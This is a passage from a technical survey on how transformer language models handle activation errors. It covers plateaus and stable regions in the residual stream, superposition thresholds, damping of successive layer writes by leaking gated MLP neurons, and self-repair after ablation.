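*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the interpolation test to five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. It measures sharpness as the maximum slope of d(α)/d(1). A slope of 10 means the output changes ten times as fast at that point as it does on average along the path.

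The median sharpness increased with model size in both families. OLMo models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump became steeper during training, though the steepness levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

A higher median could mean that boundaries become sharper or that more pairs have a boundary between them. To see which, Janiak and colleagues mapped the output over flat slices through three real activations at five points in the training of OLMo-7B. During training, smooth gradients turned into patches of nearly uniform output with increasingly sharp borders. In some slices a patch appeared to split, so both explanations may be partly right.

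The evidence that regions follow meaning comes from individual pairs. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was nearly straight when the blend went from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust", but had two plateaus and a jump when it went from "was very" to "was in". Among the book passages, the two passages in a pair consistently had the same last token when the maximum slope was below 1.2, and different last tokens when it was above 10.

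These examples better fit the narrower claim that regions follow what is likely to come next. One of the "dissimilar" pairs ends in "her" and "him", which are close in meaning but led to different predictions ("mom" and a full stop). The low-slope pairs share a last token, such as "the" or a comma, but come from unrelated passages. After one layer the stream probably still mostly reflects the token itself, so these activations would have started close together. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. A straight line doesn't by itself show that two prompts share a region, because dividing by d(1) hides how much the output changed.

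The regions are much larger than the linear pieces of the network. A ReLU network divides its input space into small pieces, called polytopes, and is exactly linear within each one. At a border between pieces, the input to some neuron changes sign. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B had opposite signs at the two ends of the blend. They typically found hundreds or thousands, but the output jumped only once. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so its pieces are only approximately linear, but the count is also an underestimate because it leaves out every earlier layer and any gate that flips twice. Most individual sign changes therefore have no visible effect, so a jump in the output must involve many neurons at once.

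Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The results may differ because they measured distances at the second-to-last layer, since the last one behaves atypically.

### Plateaus come mainly from the MLPs

In 2025, researchers traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. At every layer after the blend, they compared the blended run's distances to the two clean runs. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. The number of layers between the blend and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

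The researchers separated the effects of attention and the MLPs by freezing the output of either attention or the MLP in every layer at its average over all the blends. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs' response to the blend is therefore necessary for plateaus in this test and nearly sufficient. But they blended only the last token, so every earlier token kept its clean stream and attention had little to respond to. Attention could matter more for an error that affects every token, such as quantization error.

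Plateaus don't require normalization. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. However, that model began as one with LayerNorm, and normalization may still contribute to plateaus in the ordinary model. There, the residual stream's norm dips near a plateau's boundary, and normalization amplifies errors more when the norm is smaller.

Consistent with this, the norm of the MLP Jacobians peaks at the boundary, where each step of the blend also changes the activations most and more neurons than usual change sign. The peak looks narrower deeper in the model because the blends, which were evenly spaced at first, have moved towards the two ends, leaving few points near the boundary.

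### An example with two centres

A one-dimensional map can show how small changes in each layer add up to a plateau. Let each layer update a number x by

x_(l+1) = x_l + x_l(1 − x_l²)/4

This has the form of a residual layer, with the second term as the write. Points above 0 move towards 1 and points below 0 move towards −1, so 0 is the border between the two regions. Close to 1 or −1, a layer halves the distance between two nearby points. At the border, it increases that distance by 25%.

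The table follows an error of −0.3 from three starting points.

| Original start | Altered start | Error at first | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.66 | 2.00 |

The first error shrinks from the start, because near a centre the change in the write opposes the error. The second error nearly doubles over five layers and then disappears, because both runs are on the same side of the border. Growth over the first few layers is therefore weak evidence that an error will affect the output. The third error crosses the border, and the two runs end up at different centres.

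The example also shows how a model can have a gain well above 1 even though its errors stay bounded. Once the two runs reach different centres, the difference between them stops growing.

A real model can't map all the activations in a region to a single point, because it would lose the information that distinguishes one context from another. It can therefore contract them only along some directions.

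### Attracting basins in larger models

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for the same geometry in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and passed each point through one or more layers. They then measured how far the output moved for a small change of angle. This speed was low around a real activation and peaked about 90 degrees away on either side.

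When circles were drawn through pairs of activations, two real activations usually had a barrier between them where the speed was high. Two synthetic activations with matching statistics generally shared one basin, with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The speed at an activation did not distinguish real activations from synthetic ones, which qualifies the result from GPT-2 small. The two experiments differ in several ways. Heimersheim and Mendel measured the final output of the whole model, while Finlayson and colleagues measured the output of a few layers and, in some experiments, removed the context. But random activations, like real ones, may be insensitive to small errors over a few layers, and may differ mainly in lacking the boundaries that separate real activations from one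 another.

Finlayson and colleagues also report that synthetic activations become shorter in many layers, whereas real ones usually become longer. After more layers, the synthetic activations grow at nearly the normal rate, which they interpret as movement into more natural regions. This is indirect evidence for error correction, because a synthetic activation has no correct version to return to, so a normal growth rate cannot show that an error has shrunk.

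Their steering experiments test whether the boundaries affect behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the activation at only the first token of a response into a basin associated with refusal. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue.

In another test, a vector was added to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to make it continue English text in Chinese. One method used a single strength, tuned in advance, for every token. The other chose the strength that moved each activation to the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was still not Chinese.

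| Steering strength | Text similar to the tuning data | Text from another source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, not tuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Chosen to reach the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Locating the basin helps, especially on unfamiliar text, but most of the improvement comes from tuning a single strength. The basins therefore provide some information about when an output will change, but comparison with the best possible strengths shows that this information is far from complete.

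### Why computing in superposition needs thresholds

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because theory had predicted them. The theory starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature, an unwanted contribution called interference.

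*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the interference between features with random directions. If k features are active in d dimensions, the readout of an inactive feature should be 0 but is a random value with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The readout of an active feature is about 1. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.16.

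A threshold at 0.5 removes nearly all of the interference. That threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so interference exceeds it for only about 0.07% of inactive features. In a model with 100,000 features, that still produces about 70 false positives, and reducing them to one would take about 7,300 dimensions. The best threshold need not be 0.5. Li and colleagues show that, for a network that computes the AND of every pair of features, choosing the threshold well can reduce the required number of dimensions fourfold when active features are extremely rare.

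Interference is more harmful in a deep network, because each layer computes with the errors of the one before it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a single MLP layer that computes the AND of every pair of features in superposition. Stacking such layers can make the errors grow exponentially, so they inserted an error-correction layer after each computing layer. In a network of width d, this layer takes features with interference of around 1/√d and reduces the interference by a large factor. With these layers, the network can emulate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5 over many layers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

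A pair of ReLUs shows how such a correction can work for one feature:

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

This function returns 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75, so it turns readings of 0.1 and 0.9 into 0 and 1. Between the two flat parts its slope is 2, so it doubles the difference between 0.45 and 0.55. The flat parts and the steep part between them have the same effect as the two centres in the earlier example.

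*Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) applies the idea to many small networks, or circuits, packed into one large MLP. If T circuits of width d share D neurons per layer, unsuppressed errors grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. With 10,000 circuits of width 4 and 4,000 neurons per layer, errors grow about 3.2 times per layer, or 100,000 times over ten layers. The post also corrects the calculation in the earlier *Circuits in Superposition*, whose construction let errors grow too much over several layers.

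The corrected version uses the flat part of the ReLU to keep noise from spreading between inactive circuits. Noise then accumulates only in active circuits, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. From the second layer on, this noise grows with the square root of the number of layers crossed, so it only triples between layers 2 and 10. With thresholds, errors add up independently instead of growing multiplicatively. The construction assumes that inactive circuits tolerate small errors, so it shows what thresholds can achieve but not that trained models have them.

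*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also from 2024, reports that error accumulation limits an earlier method to one layer, while its own construction removes the error and works at any depth.

The models behind these results are much simpler than a transformer. Hänni and colleagues assume that every feature is either on or off and that few are on at once. Their networks are stacks of MLPs without attention or a residual stream, and their results hold for very large widths. They acknowledge that this way of looking at neural computation could be confused.

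### Plateaus are weak evidence of superposition

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that the results would follow even without superposition if the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, the correct behaviour rarely depends on tiny changes in the input, and the model stores and reads information along particular directions. A model whose output changed sharply around ordinary activations would often be wrong, so training should produce plateaus either way. On this view, the experiment was mainly a check that the method for measuring plateaus works.

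In reply, Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish a model with superposition from one without. But he argued that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model is insensitive, so some form of error correction is still needed, even if it differs from the one in the theory. The later experiments on GPT-2 Large partly explain the insensitivity by pointing to the MLPs, but they don't show that the MLPs are clearing interference between features. Hänni and colleagues themselves call the plateaus only weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism.

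Errors along a single feature should cross a threshold sooner than equally large errors spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some evidence for this: language models respond slightly more to candidate features than to mixtures. They measured the preference with an exponent, where 2 means no preference for single features, and found a value of about 2.3 in language models. In a small noise-removing network whose true features they knew, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along those features, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features. The small effect in language models could therefore mean that the candidate directions are only approximately right.

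Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface on which real activations lie. In preliminary tests, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

Researchers dispute whether training leads even toy networks to compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts a debate about a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 sparse features. One group argued that a network trained with the usual squared error largely exploits a quirk of the task instead of computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that penalizing the fourth power of the error does produce computation in superposition. The evidence that plateaus exist is thus much stronger than the evidence for why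 they exist.

### The distance to the boundary

Whatever causes the plateaus, their main consequence for judging an approximation is that an error of the same length and direction, at the same layer, can vanish at one token and change the prediction at another. This can happen with rounding errors as well as deliberate edits.

We can estimate how close an error is to a boundary by multiplying it by 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and finding the factor at which the KL divergence first exceeds a fixed threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel used a threshold of 0.5 in some of their tests. If the factor is 8, the error is far from the boundary. If it is 1.2, a slightly different context or a small additional error could change the output. The factor applies only to that token and direction, and the boundary may be much closer in other directions.

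An average over tokens can hide this. Suppose an error causes a KL divergence of 0.01 at 95% of tokens and 2 at the other 5%. The mean is 0.11, which is far from both values, and the median is 0.01, which gives no sign of the changed predictions. It is better to also report the share of tokens above the threshold.

Testing one layer at a time can also be misleading. Suppose that approximating any one of three layers moves the final activation 40% of the way to a boundary, so each approximation passes when tested alone. If the three errors point the same way and no layer shrinks them, approximating all three layers moves the activation 120% of the way, and the prediction changes.

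## Damping by the next layer

In many language models, a layer's update to the residual stream points partly against the previous layer's update and so cancels some of it. If the next layer responds to an error in the same way, the error starts to shrink long before it reaches the output. Researchers agree that this cancellation happens, but they disagree about whether the next layer removes particular content or weakens nearly everything it reads.

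### Successive writes that partly cancel

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. For neighbouring layers, it averaged about −0.2 in five of seven open model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The other two, GPT-2 and Phi, did not show the effect. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Writes from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed broadly the same way.

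A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 coordinates, because the cosine between two independent random vectors of that dimension has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' writes at different tokens and found that the cosine averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

The figure of −0.2 may be somewhat too strong as an average. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B and got an average of −0.12 to −0.13 over layers 4 to 20. Only the strongest pair of layers reached −0.21 to −0.23.

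The cancellation is learned during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of it after 5% of pretraining. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread. Normalization can't fully explain it. They considered whether a layer that can't measure the length of the stream might write too much and leave the next layer to correct the excess. But the cancellation also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize each part's output.

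Two layers' writes could also cancel because both depend on something earlier in the network, without one responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues added α times the previous layer's write to the next layer's input, with α between −1 (which removes the write) and 1 (which doubles it). As α rose, the cosine between the two writes fell almost linearly, so the next layer does respond to the previous write. With the write removed, the cosine often became positive, which resembles the compensation that follows ablating a component. When the team amplified the write far beyond double, the opposition began to weaken, so this damping may remove a smaller share of a very large steering vector.

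### The propose-and-reject reading

To find out which directions a layer opposes, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian J. The part of its response that lies along a small error δ depends on the inner product δ · Jδ. That number stays the same if J is replaced by the symmetrized Jacobian

J̄ = (J + Jᵀ)/2

which has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. For an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, retention after the layer is 1 + λ. At λ = −1 the layer removes the error's original component completely, and at λ = 0.5 it enlarges that component by half.

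In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues then examined the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's write. The eigenvalues of these 50 clustered near −1 and +0.5 where the two layers' writes clearly opposed each other, and around 0 where the cosine between the writes was close to zero. A layer that weakened the previous write uniformly would not produce two clusters, so the researchers concluded that the correction is selective.

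They interpret this as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses more context to remove the inappropriate ones. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only the one that fits. Some of their other results are consistent with this. Cancellation was more frequent later in a text and at tokens whose meaning depends on context, with about 12.4 opposing pairs of layers at a newline compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". They say they did not test the hypothesis.

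The answer matters to anyone who edits or approximates activations. If layers selectively remove content, whether an error survives depends on what it represents, and the next layer may remove a feature that an SAE finds at one layer. If layers instead weaken whatever they read, they should weaken most errors by similar amounts.

### Splitting the next layer's write into three terms

A negative cosine may arise because the next layer's MLP reacts to the previous write, or because it would write in the opposite direction anyway. Dam and Gopalakrishnan distinguish the two cases by running that MLP a second time with the previous write removed from its input.

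Let v be the previous layer's write and v̂ the unit vector along it. Let a be the next layer's attention write, m(x) what its MLP writes when given x, and h′ the stream that enters the MLP. Then

- **Attention**: A = ⟨v̂, a⟩ / ‖v‖
- **Co-writing**: C = ⟨v̂, m(h′ − v)⟩ / ‖v‖, what the MLP writes along v when v is absent
- **Damping**: D = ⟨v̂, m(h′ − v) − m(h′)⟩ / ‖v‖, how much less it writes along v because v is present

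The next layer's total projection on the previous write, as a fraction of that write's length, is exactly A + C − D. The layers cancel when D is larger than A + C.

Because massive activations and rogue dimensions can dominate a cosine, Dam and Gopalakrishnan left out the first token, set the five largest dimensions to zero and subtracted each layer's average write. The table gives their results for eight of the sixteen models they measured, averaged over the layers from one eighth to five eighths of the way through each model.

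| Model | MLP type | A | C | D | A + C − D | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | gated | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
| OLMo-1B | gated | −0.037 | 0.180 | 0.318 | −0.175 | −0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | gated, mixture of experts | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | gated with ReLU | 0.011 | 0.071 | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
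| Pythia-160m | no gate | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 | no gate | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.148 |
| OPT-1.3B | no gate | 0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 | 0.251 | 0.212 |

For an error in the previous write, D matters more than the cosine. If a layer's write in Llama-3.2-1B is 10% too long, the next layer's attention and co-writing terms stay about the same, but its MLP cuts the excess from 0.10 to about 0.05, since D is 0.497. The write itself falls only from 1 to 0.76, because co-writing replaces part of what damping removes. The relative error along v therefore drops from 10% to about 6.7%.

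The same calculation for GPT-2 gives a drop from 10% to 7.3%, even though its successive writes reinforce each other. A model can therefore damp errors without any visible cancellation. The calculation assumes that the MLP responds linearly to changes in the length of v. Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked this by scaling v to 0.5 and 1.5 times its length, and found that the response typically deviated from a straight line by about 13% of D.

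Cosines between a write and the whole stream have the same ambiguity. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these cosines in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. The cosine was positive at first, mostly negative in the rest of the first half of the model, and positive in the second half. They interpret this as a change from erasing information to strengthening it. The measurement doesn't show what the layers would have written if the stream had been different, so it can't distinguish damping from opposition that would have occurred anyway.

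### How a closed gate subtracts what it reads

Most recent language models have gated MLPs. Each neuron in one has two input weight vectors, a gate weight g and a linear input weight u, and an output weight d. If z is the normalized stream, the neuron writes

φ(g · z) × (u · z) × d

where φ is usually SiLU or GeLU. The gate is open when g · z is positive and closed otherwise. With ReLU, a closed gate would pass exactly nothing. SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)), however, is slightly negative for every negative t, with a minimum of −0.278, and GeLU goes down to −0.170. A closed gate therefore leaks: it multiplies what the neuron reads by a small negative number.

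The table shows the effect of one neuron alone at three gate inputs. The neuron's output weight equals its linear input weight u, a unit vector, and its gate weight is perpendicular to u. In this example, z has a component of 2 along u, and the raw stream has the same scale as z.

| Gate input | SiLU value | Neuron writes along u | Component along u afterwards | An error of 0.10 along u becomes |
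| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | +1.46 | 3.46 | 0.173 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 | 1.46 | 0.073 |
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 1.93 | 0.097 |

When the gate is open, the neuron amplifies the component it reads along u. At a gate input of −1, it subtracts 27% of that component, including any error in it. It writes −0.54 for a component of 2 and +0.54 for a component of −2, so it opposes what it reads in both cases. When the gate input is strongly negative, the neuron writes almost nothing.

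*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) had already described this reversal in single neurons. The paper classifies the neurons of 12 models by the angles between their weights. In the early and middle layers, most neurons that write along a direction they read are "enrichment" neurons, whose output points the same way as their linear input. In the last layers, neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights become more common. Judging by the weights alone, the early and middle layers should amplify what they read.

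However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token. They also found that 53% to 91% of neurons in the middle layers were "strengthening", meaning that their output weight points at least slightly along their linear input weight. (Gerstner and Schütze's categories require a closer alignment.) A strengthening neuron subtracts when its gate is closed.

Each leak is small, but an MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Suppose an MLP has 8,000 neurons in a 2,000-dimensional stream, 4,800 of them are strengthening and closed, their average SiLU value is −0.15, and the cosine between their input and output weights is 0.4. With unit-length weights, a random direction then loses

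4,800 × 0.15 × 0.4 / 2,000 = 0.144

of its size on average, or about 14%. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured, the actual average ranged from 15% to 46%.

D can also be divided among groups of neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the total was 0.497. Closed strengthening neurons contributed 0.531, open strengthening neurons contributed −0.045 because they amplify, and the remaining neurons contributed about 0.011. Across the ten models, closed strengthening neurons supplied between 71% and 140% of the damping.

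### Does the next layer single out the previous write?

If layers selectively cancel particular writes, the next MLP should damp the write it has just received more than other directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested small changes along three directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The MLP damped the change by 0.263 along the previous write, 0.289 along the same layer's write at another token, and 0.255 along a random direction.

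All ten gated models damped the other token's write more, by 1% to 14%. Damping of the previous write was within 9% of the random-direction value in nine models and 20% above it in Phi-3-mini. These figures exclude the outlier dimensions and each layer's average write. When these are included, nine models damped the previous write 8% to 20% more than a random direction, and Gemma-2B damped it 8% less.

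Dam and Gopalakrishnan then repeated the symmetrized-Jacobian test on the same model and text, adding the two comparison directions.

| Direction | Share of its top 50 eigenvalues below −0.75 | Share above +0.25 | Response along the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

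The two clusters reappeared for the previous write. But strongly negative eigenvalues were just as common for a write that the layer had not received at that token, so they are weak evidence that the layer was damping the specific write it had received.

This doesn't rule out selection. The share of reinforced eigenvalues was nearly twice as large for the previous write as for the other token's write, and most of the other models show the same pattern. Propose and reject could also explain why models damp the other token's write slightly more, since its content is less likely to fit the context. But these differences are small compared with the damping itself, so selection can account for only a small part of the average damping. The tests cover whole writes, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that only a dictionary of features could show whether layers single out particular features.

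The decomposition also explains why cancellation is concentrated in neighbouring layers. Per unit of length, the MLP two layers after a write still damps it 90% to 95% as much as the next layer's MLP does, so later MLPs damp errors similarly. But two layers on, the layer in between has usually removed part of the write, and attention writes more along it, so the average cosine moves towards zero.

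### Training, and removing the negative side

In OLMo-1B, damping (D) rose from 0.004 after 2 billion training tokens to 0.304 after 3 trillion. The cosine between successive writes became negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens. Co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175, and attention stayed within 0.031 of zero, so the growth in damping produced this cancellation.

When the cosine crossed zero, nearly all of the average damping came from open neurons whose output weights opposed their input weights. Leaking closed gates became the main source later and supplied about two-thirds of the damping by the end.

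Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the role of closed gates directly in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the released model on another 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative side of every gate's activation to zero. A control model received the same training with its activation unchanged.

| | Before | Control | Negative side removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damping D | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.002 |
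| Co-writing C | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.082 |
| Cosine between successive writes | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 |
| Loss (nats) | 2.685 | 2.723 | 2.888 |

The damping and the cancellation both disappeared in all three runs. The loss was 0.165 nats higher than the control's, equivalent to 18% higher perplexity, and the gap was still narrowing when training stopped. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same result with a larger increase in loss, 0.341 nats.

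The cancellation probably did not vanish simply because the models got worse. In a milder experiment on the ten gated models, setting the smallest half of the gate activations to zero, most of them negative, reduced damping to 74–89% of its original value. Removing random open activations until the loss was equally high left damping at 98–102%.

It is unclear whether the damping is useful. The negative side has other functions, so the higher loss can't be attributed to lost damping alone. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function, in a small set of neurons, sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models from scratch without the negative side. These models had only 32% as much damping as ordinary ones but almost the same loss (3.439 against 3.441).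 None of the small models showed cancellation, even with the negative side intact, so they provide little evidence about its purpose in larger ones.

### Models that do not fit the pattern

GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, but they damp the previous write by 0.141 through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. The writes still reinforce each other because attention and co-writing together add 0.319. Pythia-160m has the same kind of neuron, but its damping is strong enough to produce cancellation. OPT-1.3B, which has ReLU and no gates, doesn't damp the previous write.

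Developers made ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B by replacing SiLU with ReLU in Llama-2-7B and continuing training. Each model kept about 11% of Llama-2-7B's average damping, although the input and output weights of most neurons remained aligned. This fits the leaking-gate explanation, but the conversions also changed the training data or objective.

Damping varies among mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. OLMoE-1B-7B damps the previous write by 0.118, mostly through closed gates, but attention and co-writing outweigh this. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, removing the whole previous write gives a D of −0.013, so there is no damping on that measure, but the model damps a small change along the raw write by 0.125. This model's response to a small error therefore can't be extrapolated to a large one.

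Phi-3-mini appears to be an exception only in the raw measurement. Its raw cosine between writes is +0.083, but removing the outlier dimensions and each layer's average write changes it to −0.052. The same removal changes ProSparse-7B's cosine from −0.218 to +0.055. A raw cosine can therefore have the opposite sign from the cosine of the part that varies between tokens.

### Average damping does not mean that an error shrinks

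Individual directions differ widely from these averages. Dam and Gopalakrishnan computed the eigenvalues of the MLP's symmetrized Jacobian in each gated model and found that the MLP amplified 22% to 38% of directions, depending on the model. The most amplified 5% grew by at least a third along their own direction, while at least 5% lost more than three-quarters of their size. An error along amplified directions will therefore grow even in a model with strong average damping.

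Damping reduces retention to 1 − D, but the error as a whole can still become longer. In terms of D, the earlier formula for the gain of a unit error u becomes

g² = 1 − 2D + ‖Ju‖²

The error shrinks only if ‖Ju‖² is less than 2D. At D = 0.3, a response Ju of length 0.5 gives a gain of 0.81, but a response of length 1 gives 1.18. The symmetrized Jacobian J̄ doesn't determine the response's length, because it preserves only the component along the error.

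For random directions, the average of g² depends on the average damping and the overall size of J. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the size of J relative to that of I + J in Llama 3.1 8B, defining size as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. If the average damping is 0.255, the value Dam and Gopalakrishnan found for the middle layers of the Instruct version, the formula implies that random errors grow wherever this ratio is above 0.71. Early layers could therefore lengthen random errors considerably despite damping them.

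This estimate is rough because it applies damping from the MLPs of some layers to whole layers throughout the model. It also relies on the single-token, averaged Jacobians described earlier, which tend to make J look smaller than it is. Fernando and Guitchounts report that 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of I + J in Llama's middle layers had a magnitude above 1, but their own test of eigenvalues showed that we can't tell from that share whether errors grow.

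## Self-repair after a component is removed

Researchers often measure how much a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing what it writes and seeing how the model's output changes. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the component's average write over many texts (mean ablation), or its write on an unrelated text (resample ablation). The perturbation is the replacement minus the original write. It is usually much larger than a rounding error, and it lies in directions that later layers normally read.

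In many language models, removing a component changes the output less than the loss of its write to the residual stream would on its own, because later parts of the model change what they write. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct effect and actual effect

A component's direct effect is what its write contributes to a token's logit when the scale factor of the last normalization is held fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in the direct effect, ΔDE, with the change in the logit that actually occurs:

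self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it gives a ΔDE of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later layers do worse without the head's output.

Because the formula measures only one logit, it can't show that the perturbation itself has shrunk.

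### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and actual effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention or MLP component at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the lost direct effect, though they had expected at least as much because ablation also takes an input away from later layers.

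McGrath and colleagues then recomputed the direct effect of every later layer and found two kinds of compensation. In one example, after they ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the top token, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The second kind involved late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit, an effect they call erasure. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered it less.

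The repair was partial. A regression of the compensation on the direct effect had a slope below 1 at every layer past layer 13, and in the middle layers the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The regression fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, almost all the compensation came from reduced erasure, whereas attention had contributed more in earlier layers.

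These figures don't apply to early layers, which had direct effects close to zero but changed the output substantially when ablated. They come from ablating whole layers in one model, Chinchilla, on one kind of prompt. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training, so models can learn to repair themselves without dropout.

### How much the final normalization contributes

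Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. The last-layer result was surprising because Pythia-1B runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads.

Let S be the normalization's scale factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. For a head with nothing else after it,

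Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

A head's output often points partly along the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalization scale then drops from S to S′, which enlarges everything that remains by a factor of S/S′. For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling repairs 38% of the loss.

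But the normalization multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. If the correct token's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, the rescaling widens that gap by only 0.04. Repair can therefore look much larger when measured on a single logit than on the difference between two logits.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They advise treating this as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise figure. To get a usable average, they limited the share at each token to between 0 and 100%, which hides both negative repair and overcorrection. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although they discuss it as a share of the repair. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, the rescaling would account for half of the repair.

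The type of ablation affects the results. For one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

### Neurons that erase less

Reduced erasure can be damping measured at the output. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, removing the component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

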